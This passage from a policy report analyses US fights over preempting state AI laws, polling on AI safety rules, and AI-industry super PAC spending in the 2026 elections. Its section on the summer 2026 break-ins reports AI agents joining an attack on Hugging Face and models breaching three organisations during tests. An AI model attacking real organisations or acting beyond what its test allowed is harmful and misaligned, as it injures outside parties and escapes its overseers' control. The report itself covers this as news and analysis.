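The usual reply to the historical examples is that they were narrow. Bullock notes that the 1978 law left states in charge of airport zoning and airlines' liability for damaged luggage, among other things. A ban like the AI moratorium would have stopped nearly every state law about aeroplanes. Americans began using electricity at home in the 1880s, but Congress did not divide the regulation of power sales between the states and the federal government until 1935, after companies and courts had shown where the problems were. Bullock thinks Congress should override only the kinds of state law that it replaces. If it required frontier developers to publish safety plans, for example, it could reasonably override state laws on safety plans but not those on self-driving cars.

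Frazier and Thierer compared a patchwork of state laws with a coherent national market. The New York State Senate's essay in reply, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, calls this a false choice because there was almost no lasting federal AI law for the states to disrupt. Alvarez adds that large technology companies had opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a single standard, which, if true, makes them partly responsible for the patchwork.

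The burden also depends on how much state laws differ. The safety laws in California and New York and the bill in Utah had similar documentation requirements for mostly the same companies, so a developer could reuse most of its work. Bullock thinks few of the state AI laws passed so far impose a meaningful burden. This weakens the case for urgent preemption, though later laws could be more burdensome.

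Some critics also thought the moratorium unconstitutional. Hung (2026) examines it under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government, and the related rule that Congress may not order states to carry out federal policy. The objection looks strongest where the ban would have affected how a state's own courts and agencies use AI, and weaker for frontier models, which companies sell across state lines.

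### Who resisted, and what they wanted

The groups that resisted preemption stood to lose different things. Only AI safety organisations were mainly seeking to impose duties on frontier developers, and the White House's 2026 framework offered them the least.

| Group | What mainly united it | Main demand | What the framework offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and child-safety campaigners | Risk, and their role as parents | Limits on chatbots and sexual deepfakes | Parental controls, age checks, general child protection laws kept |
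| Performers | Occupation | Control over copies of voice and likeness | A possible federal right against digital replicas |
| Religious conservatives | Identity | Respect for human dignity and the family | Child protection, and limits on government censorship |
| Unions | Occupation | Protection of jobs | Training, without new regulation |
| State officials | Office | Power to legislate | Most powers kept, but not over AI development |
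| Neighbours of data centres | Place | Control over sites and electricity bills | Zoning kept, and protection from higher bills |
| AI safety organisations | Risk | Duties on frontier developers | Government expertise, with no duties on developers |

Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, spoke as both a legislator and a mother. Her legislature had just passed a law on AI and children, and wouldn't meet in regular session again for two years. She published a letter urging the US Senate to drop the moratorium, but told Woolf she wanted Texas to regulate lightly. Parents, who are exposed to a risk through their children, have an advantage over most people united by a risk because being a parent is also part of who they are and schools bring them together. The Raine family's lawsuit and testimony to Congress came after the Senate vote, so they help explain HB 286 and the later campaigns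 but not the defeat of the moratorium.

Performers feared losing recent laws against digital imitation. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice even when the recording is a simulation, and Illinois passed a similar law. Cantwell's summary said only that the moratorium could "possibly" override such laws. Blackburn, whose state is home to Nashville's music industry, took up the performers' case when she spoke of "creators". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt later endorsed HB 286, which did nothing specifically for performers. But a law on voice cloning would have met performers' main demand without requiring any testing of frontier models.

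Religious conservatives came closest to being a constituency based on identity. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that calls for caution, told Woolf that they were concerned about humanity's place in a world made by God. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon, called the industry's project blasphemous. Audits wouldn't answer that complaint, because a carefully tested machine could offend just as much. But a group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted AI development to speed up "responsibly". The Heritage Foundation, whose researchers had fought women's rights language at the UN, also opposed the moratorium. Its commentary, *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (Cochrane, 2025), emphasised children and workers rather than theology.

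Union leaders also joined the opposition. Cantwell's list of laws at risk included a 2025 New York law that bars the state from displacing its employees through its use of AI. Unions have members, dues and an established place in Democratic politics, so they didn't need a new organisation to take part. They might take an interest in safety audits because an ally demanded them, but audits would not protect their members' jobs.

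State officials had the most direct stake, since the moratorium would have taken away their power. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, organised a letter from 17 Republican governors, who praised "American AI dominance" but refused to give up their power to protect citizens. More than 260 state legislators and a large group of attorneys general also objected. These officials had staff, lawyers and easy access to senators. Most were defending their right to legislate rather than any particular law, and some would have voted against a law like SB 53.

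Opposition to data centres is a separate movement with quite different aims. Data centres house the computers that train and run AI models, and they need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Their developers usually need permission from a town or county. People who would live next door know they would be affected, can gather in one hall, and can object at a particular meeting. In James Q. Wilson's terms, the costs are concentrated on them while the benefits are spread across the country. Concern about electricity bills can also draw in households far from the site that may have nothing else in common.

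People living near data centres had little to lose from the 2025 moratorium, because an ordinary zoning law treats a data centre like other large buildings. But their complaints gained political weight as electricity bills rose. In February 2026 Trump announced that technology companies would pay for their data centres' power, and Mintz (2026) linked this to growing scrutiny of electricity costs. The White House then promised in its framework that residential customers would not pay more because of new data centres. A resident who opposes a data centre can succeed when the company builds in another county, and she may have no opinion on what the models trained there can do. If enough places refused data centres, the movement could slow AI development, but that would not require anyone to test AI models.

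AI safety organisations, including the Alliance for Secure AI, the AI Policy Network and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), were fighting for laws that mostly did not yet exist. They lobbied Congress and supplied arguments, often based on harms that other groups cared about. When ARI answered the memo on HB 286, its president, Brad Carson, accused Sacks of abandoning children online, although much of the bill dealt with catastrophic risk. The Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) likewise described the bill by what chatbots might do to young users. Such language attracts allies, but it also makes it easier for legislators to satisfy those allies with a bill on chatbots.

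### How far identity and risk explain the result

The moratorium was defeated, although Wilson's contrast between concentrated and dispersed costs would predict that a measure wanted by a few rich companies would pass. Overriding every state at once also created organised losers. Governors and legislators could see what they would lose, and so could a senator whose state was counting on broadband money. The offices these opponents held and the places they represented therefore explain the defeat better than identity or risk does, though nobody has measured how much each group affected the votes.

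Cruz and Trump attacked state laws as "woke", but this appeal to party identity failed to unite Republicans in July 2025, when Republican officials were defending laws that their own states had passed and Bannon was attacking the ban from the right. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump, later tried to separate child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". HB 286 was acceptable by that standard, but the White House still opposed it. Hostility to binding rules on developers explains that decision better than hostility to left-wing ideas.

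The coalition's members only had to agree on removing a text, like the governments that opposed women's rights language at the UN. Their alliance was much weaker when a legislature had to pass something. In Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, bills on chatbots survived in some form while duties on frontier developers disappeared. This would be expected if the constituency that supported safety rules because of AI risks was small and depended on partners with other priorities. But all three states had Republican legislatures that were open to pressure from the White House, while California and New York passed frontier laws under Democratic governors. The three cases therefore can't show how much of the outcome was due to the constituency's weakness and how much to the president's influence over his own party.

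AI safety organisations still gained a lot from the Senate vote, even though few senators were thinking about frontier models. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act before the end of the year. Under the original moratorium, neither state could have enforced its law until 2035.

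## Public opinion on AI and its regulation, 2021 to October 2026

Republican senators and governors defended state AI laws in the summer of 2025, around the time Republican voters stopped being more worried about AI than Democrats. Voters of the two parties have since moved further apart on AI in general but remain much closer on safety testing, although the size of the gap depends heavily on the poll's wording.

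### How the parties changed places

The most useful series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited.

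| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 points |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 point |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 points |

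Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, concern about AI rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between them hardly changed. The national figure has since stayed between 50% and 52% because a ten-point rise among Democrats has offset a ten-point fall among Republicans. The one-point gap in 2025 was too small to show which party was more concerned, and it became clear only in June 2026 that Democrats had become more concerned than Republicans.

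Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties did not change significantly. The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned rose only from 9% to 10%, and most of the shift was towards feeling both equally.

Opinion on jobs changed in a similar way. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats expected this. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans feared for jobs in their own households.

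The change of president is one likely cause. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measured opinion daily during 2024, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the November election. Its explanations for this are speculative. Democrats may have disliked Elon Musk's association with AI, or people may expect more from a new technology when their own party is about to govern. Axios (2026) suggested that President Trump's embrace of AI was reassuring some Republicans. In its poll with Harris, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

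A January poll of voters by Fox News (2026) supports this explanation. Only 36% of voters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 57% of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement. Conservatives usually have little faith in federal regulators, so many were probably judging the president rather than the agencies.

Party cues would also explain why the change was concentrated among liberals and conservatives, who tend to follow politics more closely than moderates do. But liberal Democrats may have had other reasons for concern, such as the layoffs that technology companies announced, and Pew's series can't separate these from the influence of party leaders. Pew also asks about AI in daily life rather than safety rules.

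### Agreement on safety testing

The poll questions closest to AI safety rules come from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports the institute's finding that 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release. It also reports that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch.

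The institute found a wider gap when it asked whether the government should create a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before companies could release them widely. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported this. The two rules are similar, but the second question named the government as the reviewer. State legislators were divided in the same way in 2021 and 2022, when the parties agreed on starting to regulate AI but disagreed about formal government regulation.

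Chance could also account for some of the difference. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) describes a poll of 1,007 likely voters that June, including 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. With groups of that size, and allowing for the institute's weighting, a party gap of less than about nine points could be due to chance. The 12-point gap on formal review is larger than that, but if both polls were about that size, the increase from no gap to 12 points falls just short of statistical significance.

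Polls on regulation in general show similar partisan gaps. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive pollster, found that in October 2026, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. In an April 2025 poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly.

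Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, concluded from the Massachusetts poll that the parties were "of one mind", because party had no significant effect after they controlled for ideology, age, education and other characteristics. This reading is generous because most American liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of what people ordinarily mean by a partisan divide. Still, most voters in both parties took the same position.

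### Division over pace, government and China

Democrats and Republicans differ more when asked how AI's development and regulation are going. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on 24–28 September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same 22-point gap in June and July, when 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI.

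The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Republicans were more likely to give high priority to economic growth and to competition with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to give it to limiting environmental harm.

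On the disagreement over China, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June, 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI.

| Question | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | Tech.co | 72% | 72% | 0 |
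| Guarantee an off switch | Tech.co | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Have government formally review the most advanced models | Fort Worth Star-Telegram | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Regulate AI more | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80% | 58% | 22 |
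| US leadership in AI is highly important | Pew Research Center | 34% | 54% | 20, Republicans higher |

Polls that ask about one goal at a time don't show how people would choose between goals that conflict. A respondent can say that AI must stay under human control and that America must beat China without considering whether one might hinder the other. Two voters who gave identical answers to both questions could still disagree about a testing requirement that delayed American models by six months, because one cares more about control and the other about staying ahead of China. Legislation involves such trade-offs, so near-unanimous support for a goal overstates the likely support for a particular bill.

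Asking people to choose between caution and speed does not always divide the parties, however. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed, but a majority of every group chose caution. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) presented the trade-off more explicitly, and most voters still chose stricter rules at the risk of losing America's lead.

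In an earlier survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats initially favoured limits on AI development. The survey found that raising the threat of China leading in AI could weaken that support, though only a minority favoured rapid development even then.

The choices in such polls are rarely balanced. Few people will argue against being "careful", and no question specified how many months of delay a rule would cause or what China might do in that time. Many Americans also doubt that the US has a lead to lose. Only 12% told Pew Research Center that the US was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and 33% were not sure.

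### One national standard or fifty

Supporters and opponents of overriding state AI laws can each cite polls in which a majority agrees with them. In a December 2025 survey for Building America's Future, 53% of registered voters preferred one national standard and 33% preferred different state standards (Reyner, 2025, *Fabrizio Poll*). The group presented a national standard as a political advantage for candidates.

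*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) found that 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. Toscano and Stone wrote it for the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against preemption.

The two results are compatible, because a voter may prefer a national standard and also want her state to act until Congress passes one. Neither poll asked about that combination. Annenberg, which had no stake in the dispute, asked in February and March 2026 who should take the lead on regulation. Of the respondents, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to choose the states, at 15%, so voters had not divided by party on an issue that had occupied Congress for most of a year.

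Question wording also determines whether either party appears to own the issue. In April 2026, 51% of voters told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, so almost all named a party. The AP-NORC poll let respondents reject both parties, and 39% did, while 23% trusted Democrats and 21% trusted Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on AI. Neither party yet owned the issue to nearly the extent that Democrats own the environment.

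### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the evaluation group METR. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

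The longest-running measure of fear of AI shows no effect from AI systems' attacks on real organisations, which should have moved opinion if focusing events do. In May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In August 2025, 58% feared a risk to the future of humankind and 20% did not, according to GovTech. Reuters/Ipsos found about the same level of belief in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers registered voters and the 2025 figure covers all adults. More than a fifth of adults were undecided in 2025, so the figure had room to rise.

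Opinion on the speed of AI also appears to have changed little. In a Fox News poll in January, six in ten voters said the use of AI was moving too fast, and Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to say so. The AP-NORC figure for September is slightly higher, at 64%, but it covers all adults and concerns the development of AI rather than its use, and these differences could easily account for a few points.

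There is better evidence that attention increased. Navigator Research asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on:

- December 2025: 7% included AI.
- August 2026: 11%.
- September 2026: 16%.
- October 2026: 21%.

On Navigator's question, AI gained four points in the eight months to August and ten in the next two months. It was then level with crime and taxes, but far behind the cost of living, which was at 61%. The timing suggests that the break-ins contributed. But AI executives were also calling for a slowdown, which Trump opposed, and candidates were arguing about data centres before the midterm elections. The answers don't show how much each of these mattered.

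Support for more regulation rose by six points over the same ten months, to 66%. The share of people who named AI among the top issues rose by 14 points. The disclosures may have given people who already wanted regulation a reason to care about it sooner. Bishin and colleagues proposed something similar about opponents of gay rights, suggesting that more of them became active while their numbers stayed the same. Politicians would notice such a change even if the share of supporters stayed constant.

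Opinion can move quickly on other aspects of AI. Annenberg interviewed largely the same panel in February–March and June–July, finishing on 19 July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, which was not statistically significant. So opinion shifted substantially before OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and the shift concerned buildings, land and electricity rather than dangerous models. Interviewing the same panel again would show the effect of the break-ins much better than comparing polls with different questions, because the panel's earlier answers predate almost all the news.

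### The missing experiment on party cues

No published experiment appears to have tested whether support for an AI safety rule changes when voters learn which party's leaders back it. The effect of an endorsement by Trump or by Democratic leaders has therefore not been measured, and claims that one party's sponsorship would cost a rule the support of the other party's voters remain untested for AI.

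Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, oversampling five Republican states and Michigan. They randomly described a congressional candidate as a Democrat or a Republican and randomly gave the candidate one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for data centre power plants. They then asked respondents whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

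Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties with their own voters. Supporting limits on state laws made little difference to Republican voters nationally, but hurt candidates with Republican voters in Michigan and Louisiana. The experiment measured how a position affects support for a candidate. It did not measure how a party's backing affects support for a position, as a party-cue experiment would. Toscano and Stone warned against taking people's predictions of their own votes too literally.

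*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) had some respondents read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively and others about Republican candidates doing so, then measured attitudes including support for regulation. Reading about deceptive use gives people a reason to think differently about AI itself, so the experiment is a poor test of how a party's endorsement would affect opinion. Among 1,477 people who liked the Republican Party much better than the Democratic Party, 41% agreed that governments should stop and temporarily forbid powerful AI.

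*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Democrats in the US and Greens in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour four kinds of AI moderation, matching what their leaders said. The leaders may have influenced their supporters, but leaders also adopt positions that their supporters already hold. A *Public Opinion Quarterly* study of about 6,000 American and Canadian adults found that people's beliefs about AI's economic effects lined up with existing political divides. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, the study concluded that politicians could readily exploit them. People who saw AI as a threat wanted to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining, so the study is more relevant to the politics of work than to concerns about AI catastrophe.

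Experiments on other subjects suggest that an AI rule could lose support when voters learn where the parties stand on it. Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on an invented free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. Merkley and Stecula's work on climate change also suggested that voters react against the other party's leaders. These findings may not fully apply to AI, because trade agreements are a more familiar subject of party dispute than incident-reporting duties.

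Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a related experiment due to run until 1 November 2026. Some participants first reflect on an economic group they belong to, some on a cultural group, and some on neither. They then divide $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI, and they also give their views on policy. The experiment could show whether thinking about identity changes what people want done about AI, but with 600 to 800 participants it will probably miss small effects. It also names no party as a sponsor.

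### What people want in seven countries

America's broad support for safety is not unusual. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice without asking people to explain their choices.

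Each proposal either promoted innovation or protected safety, relied on government or on technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. In choices between two proposals, those that put safety first won about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. This gap of 12 percentage points was roughly four times as large as the preference for government over firms or for international over national rules.

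Respondents in every country favoured safety, though in China the preference was not statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred regulation by technology firms. These differences matter more for a treaty than for a domestic testing law, because public support for international rules was weakest in the two countries with the most advanced AI industries.

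Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's sense of AI's risks affected their preferences, but their position on a left–right scale did not. Cross-country averages could hide a divide in the US, and the experiment did not link any proposal to a party. It also covered AI at work, in policing and in warfare, not the testing of frontier models. The result shows that a preference for safety need not follow from left-wing or right-wing beliefs, but it does not show what would happen if party leaders took sides.

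In Germany, by contrast, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The study used a 2023 survey of 1,506 people and measured alignment by the party they intended to vote for, grouped into left, right and other. Party choice may predict views on AI better than ideology does, especially where parties have already argued about a specific law.

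In the seven-country study, people with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else, but a stronger preference for government over firms. Most legislators and their advisers come from that group, so they may underestimate how much caution their voters would accept.

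## Company money and the 2026 US elections

By June 2026 AI had risen faster in importance to American voters than any other issue, but it still ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey by Blue Rose Research (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Candidates are fairly free to choose their position on a subject voters care so little about, so a donor may find it easier to influence candidates than the public. Two networks of super PACs tried to do this before the midterm elections of 3 November. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stricter safeguards. Both got most of their money from people and companies in the AI industry.

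### Rival networks from one industry

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025, a month after the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. Its main committee gave $5 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats; American Mission, which supports Republicans; and the nonprofit Build American AI.

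NOTUS (2026) reported that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Filings by its three super PACs account for only about $51 million, of which $50 million came from four people: Brockman, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of the rest may have gone to the nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. The nonprofit can also run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI with very little disclosure, as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

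Public First was founded later in 2025 by two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, a Democrat who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a Republican (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Public First also has an arm for each party. Its advocacy group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

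*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred a nonprofit in the network from spending its gifts on election campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers lobbying or issue advertising frees other donors' money for candidates.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Public First then formed to counter Leading the Future. This looks like the countermobilisation that Meyer and Staggenborg described, except that developers of frontier models were paying for both sides. Anthropic was paying to promote safety rules that it would have to comply with, contrary to what James Q. Wilson's scheme would suggest. Critics may attribute this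 to commercial self-interest and supporters to conviction, and the donations are consistent with both explanations.

### The crypto model

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake raised a very large sum, used it to punish a few candidates who favoured strict regulation, and gave money to friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties. The crypto industry supplied nearly half of all corporate money in the 2024 elections, according to a count by the watchdog group Public Citizen cited in Marketplace's *The rise of the pro-AI PAC* (2025). Congress and the Trump administration became friendlier to crypto afterwards.

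Much of the crypto industry's support went to people who were going to win anyway. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy. One crypto advocacy group endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, 27 of whom had at least a 90% chance of winning. A small gift to a near-certain winner may earn some goodwill and improves the donor's success rate.

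A super PAC like this has little reason to advertise its own cause. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a candidate in a Texas Republican primary, as a "Trump conservative" who would support investment in American technology and beat China. Gold found that its advertisement did not mention AI directly. Republican primary voters were more likely to care about Trump than about preemption, and praise for AI might have lost Gober votes. The message about AI was meant for politicians, who would notice who had paid for the advertisement. Another group, Alliance for a Better Future, openly promoted AI in a Kansas advertisement for Senator Roger Marshall. He lost, though the group spent only $81,000 on the race.

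*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) identified an early weakness in the comparison with crypto. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, so Fairshake could campaign without much public resistance. Far more people had an opinion about AI, and many were hostile to it. Carson made a similar argument to NOTUS in January 2026, although he had an obvious interest in predicting his rival's failure.

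### The primary that Alex Bores lost

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary normally decides who wins the seat. He was not close to the lead at the time, and Weigel thought the attack helped him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack.

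Leading the Future eventually spent a little over $8 million against Bores through Think Big. Public First spent about $15 million in his favour, and other groups that wanted stricter rules brought his support to $19 million. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, contributed $10 million to help the front-runner, Micah Lasher. If that is added to the spending against Bores, the two sides were nearly equal, at about $18 million and $19 million, though nobody has suggested that Bloomberg was paying for a position on AI.

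Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future had therefore spent $8 million in a race won by another supporter of New York's safety law. Public First's preferred candidate lost, but the result set back its policy aims very little.

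The outcome would still have suited Leading the Future if its main aim was to show other legislators the risk of sponsoring such a law. Kovacevich thought both networks were sending signals of this kind. But Leading the Future did not celebrate when Axios asked about the result, and its co-founder Josh Vlasto said it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

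The race caused the network trouble among its supporters. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing The New York Times, says he did so in September. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

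### What the success rates leave out

By Bloomberg's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85%), with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 won (59%), but neither rate is a good measure of how much the spending affected the results.

Most of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats, where one party nearly always wins. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance. It should expect 42 winners even if its money changes no votes. In an analysis published five days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

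The rates also count only the candidates a network supported, so Leading the Future's 48 excludes its most expensive campaign, the one against Bores. They give a $300,000 gift the same weight as a $4 million one.

The November results are also a poor measure of most of this spending. Leading the Future put $27.4 million into primaries, where it thought money could do more to make a candidate known and to shape positions on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A donor who helps a candidate win a crowded primary in a safe district may have already decided who goes to Congress, so the candidate's win in November adds to the donor's record but is not further evidence that the money made a difference.

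Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that Leading the Future had promised $1.5 million to three Republicans in reliably Republican districts. One of them, Aaron Flint of Montana, won his primary but lost to a Democrat in November.

His defeat was part of a Democratic wave. The party took both the House and the Senate, and in Kansas it won its first Senate election in 94 years, according to Hindustan Times' *Ken Paxton to Mike Collins* (2026). In the closest races, most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had supported them, Stan reports, citing a tally by Fortune. Several of Public First's losing candidates were Republicans, so its lower win rate is weak evidence about the popularity of its cause. By the same reasoning, the wave helped its best-known winners. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 AI law,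 defeated a Republican incumbent in a competitive district, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won in San Francisco.

White counted crypto and AI money together and found that the side it backed had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This is better evidence about crypto money than about AI money, because crypto groups had spent more than $64 million of the $74.7 million on the losing side trying to keep one Democrat, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, out of the Senate.

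Helping to elect a candidate does not guarantee that the candidate will support the donors' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after he won.

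### Reconciling the totals

Published figures for AI spending range from $27 million to $250 million, mostly because they cover different things.

| Amount | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $27 million | Rogelberg | The Bores primary, all AI groups |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Both networks, primaries only |
| $79 million | Stan | All AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats |
| At least $54 million | NDTV Profit | Leading the Future |
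| More than $63 million | NDTV Profit | Public First, by its own figures |
| $250 million | White | Crypto and AI together |

The two networks' totals add up to at least $117 million, $38 million more than Stan's figure for all AI super PACs. Stan's figure comes from a tracker run by White and covers only races for Congress. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries and roughly $10 million on the general election, about $17 million less than its total. Races for state office, issue advertising and running costs could explain much of that difference. Public First also gave $3 million to a separate committee that supported Wiener, and trackers may count such transfers under different groups.

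Both networks were small compared with the election's largest donors. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, mainly to help Republicans. Musk owns an AI company but has many other reasons to spend money on politics, so counting all his spending as AI money would be misleading.

### South Carolina

The industry spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024, than on any other competitive general election. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, much of it in the last weeks as her position weakened. White's figure is nearly $4.1 million, including money for her primary runoff.

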